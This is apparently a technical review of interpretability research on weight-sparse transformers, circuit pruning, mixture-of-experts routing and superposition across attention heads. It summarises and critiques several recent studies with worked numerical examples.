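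Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense one of similar ability, both in training and in use. Current AI chips are fast because they multiply large, full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit that pattern. On one widely used chip, the units that multiply full blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. The researchers think even chips built for sparse models could not match this speed, since they would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place.

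Activation sparsity seems to require a much smaller increase in model size than weight sparsity, since Korznikov and colleagues needed only eight times as many MLP neurons to reach the same loss. From 35 of their story models, they estimate that lowering the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width. The comparison is rough because they left the attention layers and all the weights dense.

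Extra width also didn't make the weight-sparse models fully readable. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may always be worthwhile, or that the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while the widest SAEs have millions of features. Nobody has yet kept such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues listed both this problem and the cost of training as unsolved in November 2026.

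### When pruning builds a new circuit

Drori (2026) repeated the experiments with models trained on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories, and mostly reproduced the original result, but also found that pruned circuits can misrepresent the model they come from. When circuit size was measured in nodes, which avoids the problem with edges, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks that involve choosing a pronoun. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends with a full stop or a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

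One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home" with "she" rather than "he", and about ten nodes were enough. Drori then changed the correct answer to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model trained on English stories would do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsensical answer with over 95% accuracy.

Pruning can do this because choosing which nodes to keep is a form of training. There are more than 10⁷⁸ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 5,000, and the search looks for one that gives the required answers. It may keep a node but remove the nodes that used to cancel its effect. The search selects the rare combinations of activations that make a circuit look better than it is. Gao and colleagues had argued that ablation should rarely have this effect because unusual combinations usually harm performance, which is plausible when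 the combination is random.

Pruning also produced misleading circuits for sensible tasks. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the phrase back to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and it still worked because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names. Some nodes also changed their meaning. One identified questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model, so an explanation based on the circuit would misdescribe what that node does in the full model.

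Drori's clearest test used inputs unlike those in the pruning data. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". A model can use Leo's gender to work this out, or it can take the opposite of Mia's. Both rules work when the two people have different genders, as they always did in the pruning data. The full model did well on these sentences (89%) and also when both people had the same gender (81%), so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the genders matched.

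LayerNorm makes small circuits look more capable than they are. Suppose that, just before the last LayerNorm, the full model's vector has length 10 and contributes 2 towards "she". Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces the contribution to 0.2. If pruning cuts the original contribution from 2 to 0.2 but also shrinks the whole vector to length 0.5, rescaling raises the contribution to 0.4, twice that of the full model. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. Circuits from the wider of two models also generalised better, but circuits from the narrower one generalised worse, so fixing the scale doesn't solve the whole problem.

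These experiments don't prove that the published circuits for Python are wrong. Drori set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average value because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the simple pronoun task took about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training, and leaves open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits with a sound method. The bracket counter has stronger support than most of the other circuits because Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes the errors the circuit predicts.

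Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in comparing circuits across models. They trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The circuits in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The ten most important attention heads overlapped much more when a fixed rule broke the many ties in head scores, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random.

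Low overlap means that a circuit from a sparse model can't be used to locate the matching circuit in a dense one. The two models may still use the same algorithm, since it can occupy different neurons in each. In a more encouraging test, Sheng and Fu removed the nodes that appeared only in a sparse model's circuits for proofs with several rules. Accuracy on those proofs fell, while accuracy on proofs with one rule barely changed.

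### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero, without pruning the rest of the model, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then read the most affected passages and wrote up to 100 short programs meant to describe where the weight matters. For example, a program might return "yes" whenever the current token is a number.

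To test a program, they switched the weight on only where it returned "yes", and then only where it returned "no". If L₀ is the loss of the intact model and L_off the loss without the weight, then

recovery = (L_off − L_yes) / (L_off − L₀)

inverse = (L_off − L_no) / (L_off − L₀)

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from". Deleting it raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it at those two words undid all the damage, so recovery was about 1. Restoring it everywhere else undid none, so inverse was about 0. The score was therefore about 1, above the pass mark of 0.75. A program could return "yes" for at most half of all tokens, so it could not pass by covering nearly all of them. A random choice of half the tokens would score about 0.5.

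A program can also fit accidental patterns in the text used to devise it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each program on fresh text from the same source, first on one sample and then on ten more. In the strictest test, the average over the ten samples had to pass reliably.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
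| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are shares of nonzero MLP weights. The two story models, both from Drori, give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The percentages change by as much as 30 points depending on which language model writes the programs, but the order of the four models stayed the same with every language model the researchers tried.

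The difference looks larger in absolute numbers. About 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero, which leaves about 200 nonzero weights out of every 10,000. Roughly 19 of these have a reliable description and 181 don't. In the dense model, all 10,000 are nonzero, and about 150 have a reliable description while the other 9,850 don't. The sparse model therefore has fewer describable weights, but it also has less than one-fiftieth as many unexplained ones. Some of that reduction probably reflects lost ability, since the dense model had no limit on how many weights could be nonzero and should predict stories better.

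The method can reveal details that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights raise its activation for those verbs, while others lower it for "thought" and "believed".

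A successful program describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these may have a clear role that a short program can't easily express, such as "this word refers to a person". One weight in the Python model, which helps prevent strings from closing too early, scored −0.98 when programs could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. Other weights may do several unrelated things, so no single description fits.

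Many weights have too little effect to measure, including 66 of the speech neuron's 86 incoming weights. These weights may do nothing. Gao and colleagues' training procedure is designed to keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, and they suspect that this preserves some useless neurons. But the 66 weights could also act together, like the weak activations in a SoLU layer, which would only show up if all 66 were deleted at once. Weak effects can't be the whole explanation, because only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

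### How much complexity disappeared

Most of the gain in readability requires a visible increase in width and computing. Some complexity does seem to be gone, since the sparse models do simple tasks with fewer nodes as well as fewer edges. But the evidence for removal covers only a small part of each model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

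A sparse model could match a dense model's average loss and still lack rare abilities. Gao and colleagues compared losses on individual tokens and found that sparse and dense models had high losses on largely the same ones, with about as much agreement as between two dense models with different random starting weights. This makes it less likely that the sparse models have large, systematic gaps in their abilities, although a missing ability that is very rarely needed would hardly affect the comparison.

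Some complexity may also have moved from the connections into the sizes of activations. Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, then checked whether the circuit still worked. It often did, and circuits from wider models with the same number of nonzero weights usually tolerated the change better. At a fixed width, however, circuits from models with fewer nonzero weights tended to tolerate it less well. These circuits were smaller, but each node may have had to carry more information in the strength of its activation, as the depth channel does in the bracket counter. The results were very noisy, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, counting edges overstates how much simpler the sparsest models are.

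### Bridges to dense models and partly sparse designs

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them as interpretable versions of existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model that was already trained, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the pair to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

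In one experiment, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They changed its value as if a double-quoted string had opened with a single mark, then carried the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. The bridge therefore found directions that influence the dense model's answers, but this doesn't show that the dense model reaches those answers by the same steps as the sparse model, because a bridge could find such directions even if the two computations were different.

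Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on important kinds of text, such as examples of deception. This would save computing, but the explanation might fail on deception outside the chosen examples, the same risk Drori found in pruning. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead rewrites a dense model's existing weights as sparse factors, which makes a separate sparse model unnecessary.

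Other designs make only part of a model sparse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse model as a sparse core with a dense output layer, which loses less performance than a fully sparse model. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) limit activations instead of weights. They choose the active features in stages to keep the computation for very wide layers manageable at the scale of GPT-2.

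Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained the largest partly sparse models in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They took already trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and trained them further to use fewer attention connections without raising the loss. About 0.4% of the connections were enough, so most of the original ones were dispensable. This method takes far less compute than training a weight-sparse model from scratch. But it constrains only attention, and the extra training could have moved some of attention's work into the dense MLP layers. Comparing the features in those layers before and after the extra training would show whether it did.

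## Routing inputs to specialised experts

Weight-sparse models are inefficient to run because their nonzero weights are scattered. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is sparse in whole blocks instead. It replaces an MLP layer with many separate networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Companies adopted this design to save computation, not to make models readable, and it is now standard. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that, on one leaderboard, the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures all used it. If each expert handled a single subject, these models would also be easier to understand than ordinary ones.

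### How a router chooses experts

The router is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by a token's vector x gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights g_i that add up to 1. The layer then runs the k experts with the largest weights and outputs

y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer ignores the last two experts and adds 0.64 times the first one's output to 0.24 times the second one's. Some models first rescale the two weights so that they add up to 1.

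Without further measures, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Designers usually prevent this with a load-balancing penalty, such as

α N Σ f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, P_i its average weight before the top-k choice, and α the strength of the penalty. With k = 1 and four equally used experts, the penalty is α. If every token goes to one expert with a weight of 1, it is 4α. The penalty depends on how many tokens each expert gets and not on what they are about, so an expert with a random mix of topics satisfies it as well as one with a single subject.

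Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP layer in which the router switches whole groups of neurons on or off. In the story models with a top-k rule, extra width and sparse activations both made neurons more readable. An MoE layer provides some of each with much less computation.

### Designs for experts with one meaning

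A model with a few dozen experts per layer has far more topics than experts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, therefore gave each layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so they built the experts from shared parts. In one version, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and expert (i, j) joins first half i to second half j:

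E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

U_i and b_i belong to the first half, V_j and c_j belong to the second, and σ is the activation function. A second version instead splits each expert's neurons into a left and a right group.

The two largest Monet models performed slightly worse than an ordinary model of about the same size. Averaged over eight benchmarks, they scored 50.3% and 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. With five worked examples in the prompt, they scored 53.5% and 55.0%, compared with 56.7%.

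Park and colleagues support their claim of monosemantic experts partly with examples. One expert responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian", and a different one responds to it in "Bay Area". However, in seven of the ten passages listed for the "Bay Area" expert, the highlighted word is "Water", as in "San Diego County Water Authority". The label doesn't fit most of these passages, and the expert may represent regional bodies or two separate things.

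A deletion test gives better evidence. In a Monet model trained on code, Park and colleagues removed the experts that the router used mainly for one programming language. Removing the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems that the model solved in at least one of 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, and lowered the share for the other five languages by 1.1 points on average. Removing the experts for other languages had similar effects, though the drop for JavaScript, the smallest, was 9.1 points. The experts therefore specialise by language, but the test cannot show whether a single expert does several unrelated things within Python.

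Deleting experts worked less well for toxic text. Removing the 4.1% of experts whose use correlated most with toxicity reduced the probability of a toxic continuation on the most provocative prompts from 93% to 77%. Removing 14.4% left it at 56%, so much of this behaviour depends on other parts of the model.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) reduced each expert to a single neuron, which reads one direction and writes another. They call such experts monosemantic by construction. But when they inspected the ten words that each of 8,192 experts promotes most, they found that only about 15% clearly belonged to one category, such as European capitals, and judged about 65% to be moderately polysemantic. An expert restricted to one direction can still have several meanings, because several features can share that direction.

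Some of the clear specialists affected the output as expected from their labels. Steering the router towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words from 0.17 to 0.49. Blocking an expert for numbers had no effect, because the router rarely chose it on the test prompts.

These models used a router that compares the directions of tokens and experts, which makes an expert's specialty easier to look up. This router may not make the experts more specialised, because Ternovtsii and Bilak found that steering worked comparably well with an ordinary router. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) also reports that both kinds of router gave experts similarly coherent sets of words when the rest of the training was the same.

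### A comparison on chess

Yang and colleagues instead used only eight large experts per layer in MoE-X. They replaced the experts' activation function with a ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. They also made the router estimate how many neurons each expert would activate on the current token and favour experts with low estimates.

They compared several designs by training small models on records of chess games, where the board position provides a known set of features. To calculate the coverage score, they found the neuron that best detects each property of the board and averaged those neurons' F1 scores. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect. The reconstruction score measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons.

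| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GELU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet both scored below the ordinary model they were meant to improve on. Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet's shared halves prevent its experts from working independently. The test is also somewhat unfair to Monet because it scores neurons, while Monet's designers interpret whole experts.

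Nearly all of MoE-X's gain in coverage comes from using an MoE architecture. Its gain in reconstruction over the standard MoE comes mostly from the ReLU, which alone raised the score to 0.829. The new router alone raised it only to 0.740.

The comparison with the ordinary model gives the MoEs an advantage. Yang and colleagues matched the number of parameters used on each token, which gave the MoEs 16,384 neurons in the tested layer and the ordinary model 4,096. Coverage depends on the best neuron for each property, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a good one. In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, an ordinary model with 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53, higher than that of any model in the table. The training settings may have differed, but the number of neurons could explain much of the MoEs' lead.

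On general web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 18.36 for a standard MoE of the same size. The larger MoE-X did better than its standard counterpart, with 14.78 compared with 15.43. These designs therefore seem to lose little performance relative to other MoEs.

### Toy experts with less superposition

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, examined whether routing itself reduces superposition. They extended the toy model that compresses a list of features and rebuilds it by giving each expert its own small compressed space. One comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense network had all 20 dimensions in one space, while the MoEs divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

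The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and networks that split the same number of dimensions among more experts stored fewer. Features in different experts don't interfere, since each expert rebuilds the input from its own space. The mixture-of-experts networks stored close to one feature per dimension, the most a network can store without superposition.

The way superposition is measured makes the trend less certain. The formula averages routing weights that already add up to 1, then divides by the number of active experts. If the researchers computed it as they describe, it understates superposition in the two MoEs that use more than one expert at a time. The four-expert network uses only one, so its result would not be affected.

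The dense network also had a lower loss than every MoE at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. In a smaller example with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense network stored ten features and the MoE stored eight. So the MoEs avoided some superposition by making larger errors, which doesn't fit the paper's suggestion that sparser routing need not sacrifice performance.

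An MoE can avoid both superposition and errors if it has enough experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a network with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. Each expert has room for its own features, and the router picks the expert that matches the input. But with 100 features, five present at a time, this would take about 75 million experts. The router would have to recognise all 75 million combinations, so the complexity would move from the experts to the router.

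Training produced a small version of this solution. With two features and three one-dimensional experts, the best of three networks sent inputs with only the first feature to one expert, inputs with only the second to another, and inputs with both to the third. Its loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for a network that sent every input to one expert.

### Neurons inside real experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models, six dense and six MoE. They chose 58 concepts, such as verbs, fractions in mathematical text and loops in code, and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half with the concept and half without. In every layer or expert, they picked the k neurons whose average activations differed most between the two halves, with k ranging from 1 to 64, and trained a probe on those neurons. If a probe can detect a concept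 from a single neuron, that neuron may be monosemantic.

Single-neuron probes often had nearly perfect F1 scores in the mixture-of-experts models but did much worse in the dense models. The gap narrowed when probes used more neurons. Neurons in OLMoE, an open research model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, also scored better than those in a dense model from the same family that uses all of its 7 billion parameters. Scores were highest in models with sparse routing, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, and noticeably lower in Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

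These results fit the toy models, but two features of the method favour MoEs. First, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. Suppose a neuron responds to both French text and chess notation, and the test contains 1,000 French tokens and 1,000 others, of which 500 are chess. The neuron detects all the French, but only two thirds of the tokens it fires on are French, so its F1 score is 0.8. If the router sends chess to another expert, the neuron scores 1 with the same weights.

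The filter can also raise F1 scores when the neuron's activation contributes nothing. The researchers balanced the examples before filtering and don't describe rebalancing them afterwards. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are French, a probe that always predicts "French" has an F1 score of 0.95.

The second is that they reported the best layer for each concept or, for MoEs, the best expert in any layer. This gives MoEs, particularly those with sparse routing, far more chances to score well. Each expert also receives fewer test tokens, so its score depends more on luck.

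| Model | Experts used per token | Candidates searched | Average tokens per candidate, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | None | 36 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 313 |

Suppose the probes are independent, each is really right 70% of the time, and researchers test each on a quarter of the tokens it receives. The best of 36 probes with 1,250 test tokens each would score about 73% by luck, while the best of 6,144 probes with 78 test tokens each would score about 88%. Real experts are neither independent nor equally good, so these figures don't measure the actual bias. But luck of this kind would produce the same trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to sparse routing.

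The narrower gap with more neurons is inconclusive because dense models with 64 neurons already score close to the maximum. A fairer comparison would divide each dense layer into as many groups of neurons as the MoE has experts, test both on the same number of tokens, and choose the best group on one set of tokens before scoring it on another.

Even so, an expert in normal use never processes the tokens that the router sends elsewhere, so the router's filter isn't simply a flaw in the experiment. If the French-and-chess neuron never receives chess, someone who sees it fire can conclude that the text is French. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router does some of the sorting before the neuron responds. Their result is therefore about the neurons and router together, and explaining it requires knowing how the router assigns tokens.

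### Experts that combine unrelated topics

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied how the router chooses experts in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would use it. They then generated a description of each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into a single cluster. Twenty features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters on average. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so the experts were more coherent than chance but far from having one subject. One expert was active on both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another on medical conditions and electronic components.

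The numbers depend on debatable choices. Expecting a single cluster is strict, because a broad subject such as medicine could cover several of the 50. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, so experts with a common subject had to divide its features between them, which could make each set look more mixed. But the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it and bring the experts closer to chance.

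Such mixtures could arise because topics that rarely occur together interfere little, so an expert can handle several unrelated topics more easily than several similar ones. Load balancing may also contribute. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, the penalty for uneven load pushes the router to spread that text over all the experts, including those that also handle cooking or code. This explanation is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should cover many subjects.

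Experts with mixed topics can still contain monosemantic neurons. In the expert for preprocessor directives and spices, one neuron could respond only to directives and another only to spices. Both would do well in single-neuron probes, although no single subject describes the expert. Lasy and colleagues make this point about the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues, who measured superposition in the experts' weights rather than in the router's decisions. Mixing topics could even help keep neurons readable if the router sends topics that a neuron would otherwise confuse to different experts.

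The two studies' conclusions about whole experts are harder to reconcile. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe experts from the passages where they contributed most to the residual stream, and most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. They concluded that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical documents. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same method to a wider range of passages, the descriptions scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions, which list several topics, scored 0.49 and 0.60.

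Much of the difference comes from the tests. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on the first test, where half of the examples were positive, but only 0.26 on the second, where 15% were. The first test also drew its positive examples from the expert's strongest contributions, which can hide the expert's other roles, just as the passages shown to the SoLU raters could hide a neuron's second meaning.

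In one of the failures that Herbst and colleagues analysed, an OLMoE expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations. It helped predict the "e" in "i.e." in 11 of 20 passages, but in others it completed "Answers", "jungle", file paths and web addresses.

Editing individual experts can still be useful. Lasy and colleagues cite studies which found that some experts are used mainly for certain languages, and that removing others switched a model's refusals on or off. These results show that an expert is involved in a behaviour, but it may also have other functions.

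### Sequences of experts

Ye and colleagues argue that meaning lies in the sequence of experts a token passes through. They recorded the top-ranked expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same sequence of experts often had related meanings, even in different languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another, words for cholesterol, sugar and fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took visibly different paths in a time of day, in a type declaration in code, and before a list or explanation.

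To find out why, they split each token's vector into two perpendicular parts. The router is a matrix, so it responds only to certain directions. One part lies along those directions, and the router cannot detect the other. In the middle layers of six models, the token's language and identity were mostly in the undetected part.

They then sorted each part into 32 clusters per layer and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. In samples of ten, groups based on the part that the router detects contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for groups based on the undetected part and 1.4 for groups based on the whole vector.

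At least 95% of the groups had a recognisable meaning in all three cases, partly because the groups are narrow. With 32 experts and nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible sequences of experts, and tokens that follow the same sequence are likely to have something in common. In the undetected part, the groups were coherent mainly because they repeated the same word. The figure of 4.3 is more informative because it shows that the routing signal groups different words with similar roles.

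Sequences of experts may thus be easier to name than individual experts, but there are far more sequences. The experiment also covered only one of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b uses in each layer, and did not test whether changing a token's path changes the output as the path's meaning would predict.

### Has complexity moved into the router?

The router is too simple to hold much complexity, because it computes only one weighted sum of its input vector per expert. Earlier layers compute most of the distinctions between topics, and the router uses them to choose experts. Ye and colleagues could predict the top expert 38–78% of the time from only the 2% of the input vector's coordinates with the largest activations.

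However, some of the information needed to interpret a neuron does move into the router's choice of experts. The weights of the French-and-chess neuron still allow both meanings, and only the router's choice rules one out. This kind of relocation is easier to see than the one suspected in SoLU models, because a program can list the chosen experts for every token exactly, without having to decide which weak activations matter.

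Such a list can still be hard to interpret, because a combination of experts can mean something that none of them means alone. In gpt-oss-20b there are 35,960 ways to choose 4 of 32 experts, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 of 128. In an example from a comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a forum post proposing a model with many tiny experts, one expert alone could mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". Training for better predictions would reward such codes, since they let the same experts represent more features. Superposition would then have moved from neurons to combinations of experts.

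The post describes a plan to look for pairs of experts that are active together either more often or less often than chance. This could give false alarms, since an expert for French and one for accented letters would often be active together even if each had a single meaning. A more direct test would change one expert's output and check whether the effect on the predictions depends on which other experts are active.

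Researchers could separate the router's contribution from the neurons' by running each expert on tokens that the router normally sends elsewhere. If the expert's neurons respond to unrelated features on these tokens, their apparent clarity depends on the router, but if they stay selective, training with experts has made the neurons themselves simpler. Herbst and colleagues excluded these tokens, so their results fit either possibility.

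## Features spread over attention heads and layers

Most of the constraints described so far act on MLP layers. Even if they made an MLP layer perfectly readable, the transformer's attention heads and residual stream would remain unconstrained and could contain features that can't be found by examining individual neurons.

### Room outside the neurons

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the heads in a layer as working independently and adding their outputs to the residual stream x:

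new x = x + Σ_h (output of head h)

Each attention head's output is added to the residual stream with no nonlinearity in between. If two heads attend to the same tokens, the rest of the network receives the same vector whether one head writes a signal at full strength or each writes half of it. Little in training therefore favors keeping a function in one head. Inspecting the residual stream's coordinates one by one would not reveal the shared signal either, because the stream has no preferred coordinates.

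Layers add their outputs in the same way. An early layer can write a weak signal for French text, a later one can strengthen it, and another can subtract it once the network no longer uses it. A constraint on neurons affects what each MLP layer computes, but it doesn't stop several layers from contributing to the same signal.

Attention heads may also do some of the computation usually associated with MLP layers. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found a few features in the output of attention layers that depended only on the current token, so these heads were computing something locally as well as moving information between positions.

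### Three phrases in two heads

An attention head copies the same information from a given token regardless of which position receives it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan used this limitation to study whether computations are spread over several heads.

In one experiment, researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. In a skip-trigram, an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one, as when "keep … in" predicts "mind". One head cannot handle several skip-trigrams without errors if they share an earlier token but have different endings. When the data contained more of these incompatible patterns than the model had heads, the model spread each pattern over at least two heads.

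For example, suppose two heads have to complete "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … under wraps". With full attention on "keep", head 1 adds 4 to the score for "mind", −4 to the score for "bay" and 2 to the score for "wraps", while head 2 adds −4, 4 and 2 to the same scores. Any attention not on "keep" goes to a token from which the heads copy nothing.

| Current token | Attention to "keep", head 1 | Attention to "keep", head 2 | Scores for mind, bay, wraps | Probability of the right word |
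|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | 4, −4, 2 | 88% |
| at | 0 | 1 | −4, 4, 2 | 88% |
| under | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 2 | 79% |

The probabilities come from a softmax over the three words. No single head is responsible for "wraps", which has the highest probability only because the heads' other contributions cancel. This sharing causes interference, so "wraps" also gets a 12% probability after "keep … in". If each head handled only one phrase, the model's prediction for the ending of the third would be no better than chance.

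Someone who studied head 1 alone might label it "keep in mind" and treat its attention from "under" as a mistake. Deleting the head would seem to confirm that it matters for "mind", but it would also make the model give "bay" a 72% probability after "keep … under".

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another reason heads share work. If what should be copied from one token depends on other earlier tokens, heads that attend to different tokens have to combine their outputs. A commenter on the same post objects to the skip-trigram construction, arguing that a one-layer attention model is not a set of skip-trigrams. On this view, the two heads in the example compute one table of scores, and the reader chooses to divide it into three phrases. A function may look spread out only because nobody has described it in the right terms.

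### Heads with several roles

A single head can also have several unrelated roles. Researchers found such a head in a four-layer transformer by classifying about 5 million of its attention patterns. It often attended to the last few tokens. Elsewhere it performed induction, finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token after it. In code, it attended from one line's indentation to a deeper indentation earlier in the text.

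To test whether these roles mattered, the researchers wrote prompts for each one and, at the relevant position, forced the head to attend only to the start of the text.

| Role | Right top prediction, head intact | Right top prediction, head redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Recent tokens | 100% | 80% |

The prompts followed templates designed to bring out each role, so the figures don't measure how much each role matters in ordinary text. But this transformer has no MLP layers, so changes to neurons cannot have made its head polysemantic. Such heads seem to be common, since researchers who inspected every head in the smallest GPT-2 model estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

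An attention head can have several roles without being in superposition. An MLP neuron can add only one fixed vector, so if it has several meanings, other neurons have to show which one applies. By contrast, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that a head can write in many directions, which lets later layers tell its roles apart without help from other heads. One head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks. Its queries, keys and outputs for these three roles form separate clusters. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head is also in superposition with others.

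Even the attention head's clearest role was hard to describe. Its attention patterns suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits in the same way. Testing each year showed that the head attended strongly only to years up to 1986.

A head can also seem to have more roles than it does. Another head in the same model helps answer multiple-choice questions but activates most strongly on quite different texts. In the cases that Luger and colleagues examined, it always copied content that earlier layers had marked as relevant. Their best guess is that it has one general role, though they are not fully convinced.

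### Shared work in trained models

To test for superposition across heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a transcoder with 100,000 features to imitate a layer of an 18-layer language model. Each feature could move between tokens using its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

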